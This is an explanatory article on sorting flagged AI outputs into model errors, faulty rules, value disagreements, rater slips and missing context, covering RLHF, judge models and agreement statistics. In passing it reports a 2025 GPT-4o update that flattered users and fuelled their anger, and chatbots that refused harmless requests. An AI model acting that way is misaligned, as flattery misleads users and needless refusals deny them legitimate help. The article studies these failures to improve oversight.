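# Telling model errors, flawed rules and value disagreements apart in feedback on AI outputs

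## What a flag on a model's output can mean

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from judgments about their answers. For example, a paid worker might compare two replies and pick the better one, a user might click thumbs-down, or another language model might grade a reply against written rules. A flag is a judgment that an output is wrong or worse than it should be, and the rater is the person or model that makes it.

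A developer can learn little from a flag alone except that something bothered the rater. The model may have broken a clear rule, the rule may have been badly written, or people may disagree about what it should require. The rater may also have misread the answer or seen too little of the conversation. The developer might retrain the model, rewrite the rule or ask someone to decide a contested question, and the wrong choice can make things worse.

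### How judgments enter training and scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this kind of training common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by scoring each answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

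The usual reward model ties scores to choices with one formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a 2-point lead wins about 88% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to fit raters' choices. A flagged answer counts as the loser of its pair, so its score drops and the language model then produces fewer answers like it. The formula has no term for the rater's reason, so a dangerous dosage mistake and a matter of taste both lower the score. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only the better of the two, and both can be wrong.

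Users' clicks can feed into training too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating each response on several reward signals, including correctness, safety, fit with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour.

Models now do much of the rating. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models has little noise and more bias. A tired worker's slip spoils one comparison, but a judge model (a language model that checks whether outputs comply with written rules) can misread a rule the same way thousands of times.

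Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early large-scale use of such feedback. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revisions. The new model then writes pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and the developers use these choices for reinforcement learning.

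Evaluation scores combine the same verdicts. OpenAI's alignment blog describes an automated grader that receives the company's rules, a conversation and a rubric for the case, then returns a compliance score from 1 to 7 and a rationale. *SpecEval* (2025) used judge models to audit 16 models against their developers' published rules. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84%. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and scored below that on some subjects, including regulated advice such as medical advice. A low score there could come from the model, the wording of the rule or the judge.

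### What the written rules are for

A specification is a document that describes how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and a content policy can also serve as one. One purpose of a specification, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is to help people tell whether a behaviour "is a bug or a feature". Without one, a rater who dislikes an answer and a developer who intended it have no shared text to check the answer against.

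A model doesn't always follow its written rules. OpenAI aims its specification at behaviour up to about three months ahead, so some gap between the rules and a model's current behaviour is deliberate. Training can also miss rare situations or accidentally teach something inconsistent with the rules. Feedback is supposed to narrow the gap. OpenAI explains in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it starts from the principles in the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach models how to apply them.

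### Three main causes, and two more that look the same

A model error is an output that breaks a rule when it is clear how the rule applies to the case. You can confirm one by comparing the output with the rule.

A specification error is a fault in the rule. The rule may be ambiguous, contradictory or too coarse for the case, it may not cover the case at all, or it may require something its authors did not intend. Identifying this kind of error means comparing the rule with what its authors intended. The model may have followed the text exactly.

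A value disagreement is a disagreement about what the rule should require that remains after everyone agrees on the facts, the context and the wording. The parties share no standard that would settle it. A rater can understand exactly what the rule's writers meant and still object.

Rater error and missing context produce the same flag. A rater error is a judgment that the rater would withdraw on a second look, or one that ignores the instructions. Context is missing when the item gives too little information for anyone to judge it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where a rater needs to know who wrote the text before deciding whether it is hate speech. Researchers have listed causes in finer detail, but these five are enough to show how little one can conclude from a flag alone.

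### One medical answer, flagged as "too cautious"

People have long complained that chatbots are too cautious. Lambert recalls models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. He attributes this partly to the training method and partly to the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings, such as the standing instructions in a system prompt.

In a constructed example, an adult asks a chatbot whether she can take paracetamol and ibuprofen on the same day for back pain. The model replies that it cannot discuss medicines and that she should see a doctor. A rater marks the reply "too cautious". The specification contains this rule: "Answer general questions about over-the-counter medicines from the package information, and mention when to see a doctor." The rule plainly covers her question, so the refusal is a model error.

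Now keep the flag and change one fact.

| What is different | Cause of the flag |
|---|---|
| The rule is only "Be careful with medical questions." A refusal fits it, and so does an answer with a warning. | Specification error (ambiguous rule) |
| The rule is "Refer every question about combining medicines to a doctor." Its authors were thinking of prescription drugs. | Specification error (unintended demand) |
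| The rule is the one in the row above, but its authors did mean to include over-the-counter medicines. The rater knows this, accepts their account of the risks, and thinks adults should get the information anyway. | Value disagreement |
| The reply does answer the question, in a second paragraph that the rater skipped. | Rater error |
| The rater sees only the last exchange. Earlier messages may mention kidney disease, which makes ibuprofen risky. | Missing context |

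In the second and third rows, the model behaves identically and correctly follows the text it was given. Reviewers can't tell the two cases apart by examining the output, so someone has to ask the people who wrote the text what they meant.

Real documents contain vague wording similar to that in the first row. In a study by He and colleagues, five judge models applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution to real conversations. "Demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" was among the five rules the judges disagreed on most. The text that settles a case may also be in another document. Anthropic provides for supplementary guidelines on specific issues, such as medical advice, so a rater who has only the constitution could think a case is ambiguous when a guideline settles it.

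Decent evidence links missing information to disagreement in medical judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians judged whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For a subset of cases, a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the user's question. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. However, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so they can't show why an individual answer was flagged.

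### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If the developer treats the ambiguous rule as a model error and retrains, the model learns whichever reading of "be careful" the judge model applies, whether or not the rule's writers would have chosen it. He and colleagues found that for 20 of their 56 rules, at least one of the five judges dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges also tended to read rules broadly by default, to a degree that varied with the model and the rule. Training with a different judge could therefore produce a different policy from the same rule. These were mid-sized open models, and stronger judges may agree more often, but they could still agree on a reading that the rule's writers never intended.

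The opposite mistake is to rewrite a rule that was already clear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. According to OpenAI's early account, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Rewording the Model Spec would not have changed those signals. OpenAI changed the system prompt and then restored the earlier model.

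Even when the model is at fault, retraining it on near-copies of the flagged case can make the problem look fixed when it isn't. When Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas resembling one of its tests, the model behaved badly less often on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, however, improved behaviour well beyond the cases in the documents.

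Treating a value dispute as an error does less visible harm. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The rest include ambiguous tasks as well as value disputes. A developer who counts every minority verdict as a mistake will therefore train some value judgments out of the model along with the errors. In the medical case, the model would come to favour either access to information or protection from risk, and users would never learn that anyone had chosen. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values, so a smarter model would not remove the need to choose.

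Blaming raters for disagreement can harm them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research on project managers who treated low agreement as worker error, rejected large amounts of work and withheld pay for it. Widespread disagreement was more likely due to unclear instructions or items with too little information, so replacement workers would have faced the same problem.

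### Agreement, kappa and being right

Developers often start with inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same verdict. When one verdict is common, the raw percentage makes raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 medical answers. Each flags 20 as too cautious, but only 10 answers are flagged by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 80%.

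Two people flagging a fifth of the answers at random would also agree a lot. Both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes 68% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had flagged 50 of 100 answers and they had agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. Borgohain and Mariathas report a real example in which three language models sorted the benchmark's criteria into types. Observed agreement was 0.80, chance agreement was 0.65, and kappa was about 0.43. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can be used when some ratings are missing. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers have no clear threshold for a "good"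 value on any of these measures.

A high kappa shows that the raters agree with one another, but they may all be wrong. As Harvey and colleagues explain, raters can share a flawed assumption or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If the training handout for the medical task wrongly defined any mention of a doctor as over-caution, raters could reach a kappa near 1 while flagging good answers. Low agreement does not prove an error either. In HealthBench, 94% of cases have exactly two physicians, so most splits are one against one, and a model that sides with either physician has not obviously made a mistake.

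Judge models that agree with human raters about equally well can also give different scores. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with HealthBench's physician judgments, OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for another judge, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians measured against each other. Yet when Gemma graded answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the score was 6.9 points above the one OpenAI published, and 11.6 points above it on the hard subset. The two scores come from separate runs of the model, so the judge may not explain the whole gap, but the MeditronFO team stopped comparing its scores with published ones.

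## Choosing categories that point to a fix

An agreement figure such as kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. To fix a flagged disagreement, a team needs a list of possible causes, and researchers have published at least half a dozen. Most of them wanted to describe disagreement, which takes finer distinctions than fixing it. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts disputes about whether one sentence follows from another into ten categories, with separate ones for "implicature" and "presupposition", two ways a sentence can suggest something without stating it. Linguists have good reason to separate the two, but a project manager would probably respond to both by telling raters how to treat things a sentence only suggests.

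Routing means sending each flagged case to the people who can fix its cause. For routing, two categories need separate names only if they lead to different fixes.

### Five sources of bad annotations

Harvey and colleagues come closest to providing such a list. They study annotation, which means attaching labels or judgments to data and includes rating model outputs. They reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects in education, law and machine learning. They argue that problems that look alike in the finished data can come from different parts of the annotation process, and they name five sources.

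| Source | What went wrong | Suggested fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions. | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or remove some of them |
| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information to settle the answer. | Improve the instructions, refine the set of labels |
| Impossibility | The item itself contains too little information. | Reprocess the data or remove the item |
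| Subjectivity | The answer depends on unstated values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions. | Improve the instructions, refine the set of labels |
| Identity | The annotator does not belong to the population whose judgment the project wants. | Remove those annotators |

Separating ambiguity from impossibility is useful because better instructions can't help a rater who has seen only half of a conversation. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting raters mark an item as impossible to judge. Their example of an identity problem is a language model that supplies judgments for a project meant to collect human preferences, where it is the wrong source even if it judges carefully.

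Ambiguity and subjectivity have the same fixes in this table, which is fine for many annotation projects. If raters differ over whether an essay is "clear", the manager can define the word, and the raters can apply the definition even if they disagree with it. The labels then become more consistent, whether the raters differed because of vague wording or taste.

It works less well for rules that govern a public chatbot. Making a rule more precise will not resolve objections from raters who already understand what it was meant to say. Someone with the authority to decide what the chatbot should do has to consider those objections.

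In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) prescribe training and quality control when raters misunderstand the task, clarification when a policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when people hold different values. They concede that policy ambiguity and value differences can overlap. For example, one published principle asks a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and anyone who clarifies it must choose whose understanding of those words to use.

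Harvey and colleagues recommend checking whether a problem comes from ambiguity or subjectivity before acting on it. The check would have little point if both called for the same response. They suggest measuring test-retest consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same verdict on the same item later. This measure can miss ambiguity, because a rater who reads a vague phrase the same way every time will look as consistent as one with a firm conviction. Ambiguity and subjectivity should stay separate categories because different people have to approve the fixes, even when both fixes end in new wording.

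### What people dispute in chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreements between raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two preference datasets mentioned earlier. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, with three to five people scoring each answer. Raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding those where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. The researchers studied 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes.

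| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
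| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because one dispute can have several causes. To test the list, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new examples from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. That is respectable agreement for ten categories, but the coders had helped write the list, so outsiders might agree less often.

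The list is more useful for understanding raters' tastes than for deciding what to do. Length is the largest cause of disagreement in both datasets, and a developer could respond by choosing a default length or letting users set their own. "Errors" is harder to act on because it identifies a fault in an answer but not whether one rater missed it or the raters weighed it differently. If a rater missed the fault, answers need to be rated more carefully. If the raters weighed it differently, someone needs to decide how much such faults matter. The model may need retraining in either case.

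Refusals have the same problem. One disputed MultiPref request was for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One model helped and the other refused. To choose a fix, a developer would need to know the rules on fiction and whether the raters accept them.

Judge models can hide such disputes. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge model picked a winner in 73.8% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on a preference. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. The researchers also used a model trained to predict disagreement to select the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge model, and inspected them. In 21 of these, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer in all 21. Unless someone sends such cases to a decision-maker, the judge's preferences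 in effect become the policy.

### Patterns, slips and missing information

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a broader survey of language research, divides the causes of disagreement into data factors such as ambiguous text, task factors such as unclear instructions or a badly designed rating scale, and annotator factors such as background, preferences and carelessness. It also separates systematic from random variation. Extra ratings tend to average out random slips, but they don't remove a systematic difference, which a model can learn to predict.

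A systematic difference between raters need not come from their values. Oesterling and colleagues analysed DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated 350 conversations for safety. Some raters regularly flagged a conversation because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the model's reply. Clearer instructions could fix this.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) make a more useful distinction for this purpose in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*. They call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get missing context, relevant expertise or more time. Differences in belief are irreducible. This distinction helps separate value disagreements from the rest, but the reducible cases still need several different fixes.

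The mix of causes also depends heavily on the task. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) coded why people had disagreed about whether 2,574 tweets were offensive. They listed subjectivity as the main cause for about two-thirds of the tweets and careless work for only 12. But the coders inferred subjectivity from features such as swearing or a divisive topic, without asking the raters, so the two-thirds figure is partly guesswork.

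Lawyers showed a different pattern. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two human rights experts to mark the facts relevant to the outcome of court cases. The experts' agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.24. Kappa was 0.09 where the court's database had omitted the allegation in question and 0.28 elsewhere. The experts agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes (0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). Missing or imprecise information about the allegations seems to have mattered more than differences of opinion. A team therefore shouldn't assume its flags will have the same causes as someone else's.

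### A working list of causes and owners

All these lists give reasons why raters differ, so few of their categories fit a flag that is correct. Every rater may agree that a model broke a clear rule, so a list for sorting flags needs a category for model error.

Identity doesn't need its own category, because an identity problem affects everything a rater produces and the team can check for it when choosing raters. Ambiguous, contradictory and silent rules can share one category, since the same editors would revise them all. That leaves the five causes from the medical example, each of which now has a deciding question and an owner.

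| Cause and definition | Deciding question | Example | Owner and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model error:** the output breaks a clear rule. | Do people who know the rule agree on what it requires here, and does the output fall short? | The rule says to reply in the user's language. The model answers a French question in English. | The training team changes the model or its system prompt. |
| **Specification error:** the rule itself is faulty. | Must the text change before a careful reader would reach the result its authors want? | A safety policy doesn't say whether a model may respond to a harmful remark by changing the subject. | The specification's editors ask the authors what they meant and revise the text. |
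| **Value disagreement:** people differ over what the rule should require. | Does the objection remain after someone explains what the rule means and why? | The rule allows help with a game about overthrowing a government. A rater understands the rule and thinks it is wrong. | A named decision-maker chooses a policy, which may make room for more than one view. |
| **Rater error:** the judgment is a slip or ignores the instructions. | Does the flag fail a second reading of the item and the instructions? | A rater marks a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was offensive. | The manager of the rating work corrects the verdict and retrains the rater, or rewrites the judge model's prompt. |
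| **Missing context:** the item gives too little information. | Would a careful rater with perfect instructions still be unable to decide? | The rater sees one message from a long thread. | Whoever prepares the items adds the missing material or removes the item. |

A team should name the person or group who will decide value disagreements before the first one arrives. Otherwise the editor is likely to settle the disagreement while tidying the wording. A product team can choose a default answer length, while a dispute about dangerous information may need senior staff or outside consultation.

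The example of changing the subject comes from DICES, where some raters flagged replies that avoided a harmful remark without rejecting it. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as an ambiguous policy, but some of those raters might have objected even if the policy had expressly allowed such replies, which would make it a value disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows which raters disagree and about what, but not why. Finding out whether a rater would still object under a clearer policy requires talking to the rater as well as looking at the rating.

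### Testing whether people can use the list

Before relying on a list, a team should have two people independently sort the same sample of flags, including hard cases, using only the written definitions and questions. The team then calculates kappa for each cause separately, treating every flag as either "this cause" or "anything else".

In a constructed example, two coders sort 100 flags and choose the same cause for 72 of them. The separate figures are more worrying than the overall kappa of 0.63.

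| Cause | Coder A chose it | Coder B chose it | Both chose it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0.78 |
| Specification error | 23 | 23 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Value disagreement | 17 | 17 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Rater error | 15 | 15 | 12 | 0.76 |
| Missing context | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

Suppose that in 18 of the 28 disagreements, one coder chose specification error and the other chose value disagreement. Merging the two would give the combined category a kappa of 0.92, but the category would no longer show who should act. The team should first sharpen the question, perhaps by requiring coders to note what the rule's authors said they meant, and test it again on new flags. If coders still confuse the two causes, the team can use a temporary category called "ask the authors" and separate the cases once the authors have answered. It should merge the categories permanently only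 if both have the same fix and the same owner.

Clearer definitions can help. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared human coders with 13 language models in replications of 14 political science papers. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among the human coders and among the more capable models.

Detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement, though. In an astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a human-human kappa of only 0.17 for a set of outcome categories, despite ordered decision steps and worked examples. The paper proposed using fewer labels, writing criteria that coders can check, and measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge against the labels. Another option is to keep the categories but limit how they are used. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people agreed only moderately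 on 13 types of error (kappa 0.41, with partial credit), so the researchers used the types only for description. A team could similarly use an unreliable cause label to find cases worth reading, but not to trigger retraining.

The two coders should be people at first, even if a model will later do the sorting. In the astronomy pilot, two leading models agreed at a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the kappa between human coders. A team that had tested only the models would have thought the categories worked.

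Low agreement between a model and a person can be misleading too. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied a category of maths mistake in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. A judge model and native speakers of 11 languages agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were correct (kappa 0.93), but hardly at all on whether wrong answers fitted the category (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66, which suggests that the category was usable despite the low agreement with the judge model.

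Beesetty then gave the same judge model the instructions the people had received. Its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same items, so the original prompt caused most of the disagreement. The study covers one category and eight kinds of school maths problem, and both groups of people saw the same worked example, which may have helped them agree. Still, the result is a strong reason for a team to try a second human coder before abandoning a category.

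Someone should also read the items on which coders disagree. Beesetty's judge model originally applied the category 1.81 times as often as people did, but the ratio fell to 1.17 when two problems were excluded. The Bengali and Chinese translations of those problems omitted that some puppies had spots. The reference answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. Models that answered 11% had correctly solved the problem as translated, and the judge had classified a translation error as bad reasoning.

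### Flags with more than one cause

Many cases have more than one cause. Sandri and colleagues gave about 40% of their tweets more than one label, most often pairing subjectivity with missing information. In Beesetty's data, 50.1% of failures showed evidence of more than one category.

Forcing each case into a single category can distort the totals. Beesetty's software checked the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Reversing two checks changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models tested. Across all the orders that could affect the result, the share of failures in the original category ranged from 26% to 76%, even though the underlying evidence was the same. A team should therefore record every cause that applies and report how many flags have more than one. It still needs an order for its checks, but it should keep checking after the first match.

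Each cause then goes to whoever is responsible for fixing it. Suppose the rater in the medical example objects both to the model's refusal and to the rule's requirement to mention when to see a doctor. Retraining can address the refusal, but the objection to the rule needs a separate decision.

Sometimes one repair has to wait for another. An apparent model error may turn out to be the right reply once a missing earlier message is read, so the training team should see the full conversation before changing anything. Work on a specification error can also reveal a value disagreement, as when an editor asks two authors what a vague rule means and they want different things. The editor should then pass the case to the decision-maker and revise the wording after the decision.

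## Collecting feedback that lets the causes be separated

A thumbs-down doesn't contain enough information to sort flags by cause. In a hypothetical example, a user tells a chatbot her family's income and asks which of two parties she should vote for. The chatbot's specification includes the rules "State facts accurately" and "Do not recommend a party or candidate." The chatbot describes both parties' tax plans and declines to choose. Three raters give the reply a thumbs-down.

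The first rater noticed that the model got a tax rate wrong, which is a model error. The second understands the no-recommendation rule but thinks an adult who asks for a recommendation should get one, which is a value disagreement. The third skimmed the reply and mistook a description of one party's plan for an endorsement, which is a rater error. The developer sees three identical clicks without the reasons behind them, and a choice between two replies would hide those reasons too.

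A score out of five has the same weakness. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored 900 outputs by their own criteria, while a second group marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs. Refusals lowered the overall score most and false statements much less, so a developer who looked only at the scores could easily overlook the false statements.

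### One question about the reply and one about the rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking for a judgment. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, while in descriptive annotation they give their own view. If raters disagree when applying a rule, someone has misapplied it or the rule is inadequate. If they disagree when giving their own views, they may simply have different beliefs, although disagreement caused by careless answers looks the same.

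To compare the two, the researchers asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

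The control group is the most useful one for designing a feedback form. Its members answered a question about criteria, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and the two groups tended to split over the same posts. Raters with a vague rule apparently fall back on their own views. The researchers picked posts that had divided earlier raters, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary posts.

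High agreement on a prescriptive question can also hide a bad rule. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of a university project that classified television programmes by violence. The team worked hard to get its raters to agree, and *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A form that recorded only whether a programme met the criteria could not have revealed the flaw in the criteria.

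Röttger and colleagues advise dataset builders to choose one approach and stick to it. That makes sense for a dataset with a single purpose, but a team diagnosing flags needs both kinds of judgment about the same reply. It can get them by asking whether the reply breaks the rule and whether the rule is right in this case.

| Does the reply break the rule? | Is the rule right here? | What to check first |
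|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Whether a second reader also sees the breach. If so, it is probably a model error. |
| Yes | No | The rule, before anyone retrains the model to obey it. |
| No | No | What the rule's authors intended. The cause is a specification error or a value disagreement. |
| No | Yes | Whether the complaint falls under another rule, or under none. |
| Cannot tell | Any answer | Whether the wording is unclear or the item lacks context. |

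A single rater may struggle to judge each question separately. Hosking and colleagues included replies that the model had written for a different request. Raters marked these replies as less factual, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression apparently affected the rest of their ratings. The order of questions may also matter. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how judge models differ, asked its human raters for an overall preference before asking about specific qualities, and it lists possible anchoring on the first answer as a limitation. Röttger and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each question to different people. A team that can't do this could reverse the order for half its raters and check whether the answers change.

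### Reasons, rules and "cannot tell"

A written reason is the most direct evidence of what bothered a rater, and it takes perhaps half a minute to type. Choosing from a menu is quicker but records much less detail. Raters in one preference study chose their reason from "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other", and the choice had no clear relationship with whether they agreed. Choosing "more accurate" also doesn't identify the specific error, such as a wrong tax rate. Asking raters to quote the words that decided their verdict gives a second reader something to check. Analysis of the reasons belongs with the work of ruling out rater error.

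The rater should also name the rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotation projects normally don't record which guideline a rater relied on. Without that record, two raters who both say "breaks the rules" may have different rules in mind without anyone knowing, and an editor can't find all the disputed cases under one rule. Choosing from a list takes seconds if the specification is short. For a long one, the software could suggest a few likely rules, though raters might then overlook the others. The list also needs a "no rule covers this" option, or raters will file gaps in the specification under whichever rule sounds closest.

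A "cannot tell" option lets raters avoid guessing, and they may still answer most questions. In *JudgeProfile*, seven raters who could abstain answered about 91% of the questions about overall preference and 97% of those about specific qualities. The study used only 23 pairs of replies, but judge models had disagreed on most of them, so the questions were not especially easy. The form should ask why the rater can't tell, because missing context and unclear rules need to be reported to different people.

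### When more than one answer is reasonable

Sometimes a rater has all the information and still thinks two verdicts are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study this situation, which they later called rating indeterminacy. A forced-choice question makes the rater pick one verdict, while a response-set question lets the rater tick every reasonable verdict.

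The two formats can give very different pictures of the same raters. Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply breaks a rule:

| | Only "breaks it" is reasonable | Only "does not break it" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced-choice result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 to 40 |
| Reply B | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 to 40, if the 80 split evenly |

Forced choice produces the same 60 to 40 split for two replies that raters see differently. Raters of reply A fall into two opposed camps. For reply B, no one rejects the majority verdict, and most raters think the rule allows either reading. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers can't recover raters' underlying opinions, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options cover every combination a rater might want. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "both are reasonable" option is enough. That option should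 be separate from "cannot tell", which is for raters who can't see enough of the conversation to judge.

The choice of format matters when a team validates a judge model, which means comparing its verdicts with people's before trusting it. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed online comments whose recoverable labels combined "not toxic" and "hard to say". Assuming that no rater in the combined category would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human decisions about which comments to suppress 61% of the time and Mistral Small 6%. If 30% of those raters would have accepted it, the figures become 55% and 84%, which reverses the ranking. These are old models, but using a newer one wouldn't help anyone work out what the raters meant.

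The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. Adding a "maybe" option can also save money. In the earlier paper's simulations, one rating per item with this option led to judges as good as those chosen with three ratings per item without it, though real raters may use "maybe" less carefully than simulated ones.

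### How many raters, and who they are

Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that most researchers use one to five raters per item. Three is too few to show how divided people are about a single reply. If 60% of all raters would flag it, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), while ten will all agree less than 1% of the time.

A team that collects several ratings per item should keep them all. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three software benchmarks that had combined each item's ratings into one label. In one benchmark, six people had scored from 0 to 4 how well programmers' notes described changes to their code. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the notes, and for nearly half of the notes, the scores were at least two points apart. Anyone using only the combined labels would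 have treated both groups as equally settled.

More raters per item means fewer items for the same money. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, summarise their earlier study *Forest vs Tree*, which found that adding raters made comparisons between models more reliable than adding items did. About 1,000 ratings, with more than ten per item, captured the range of human responses well. But the best balance depends on the purpose. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, with a large enough budget, labelling more items can be better for a simple comparison of two models. Diagnosing flags requires knowing how people disagree about particular replies, so it needs more raters on each.

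Each rater should have a permanent, anonymous code, which takes little effort to assign and shows whether 50 flags came from 50 people or from one. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models using the safety ratings in DICES, and ignoring who had given which rating made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 5,000 ratings, a difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.019 when they ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when they tracked each person across conversations. (A p-value measures how easily chance could produce such a difference.)

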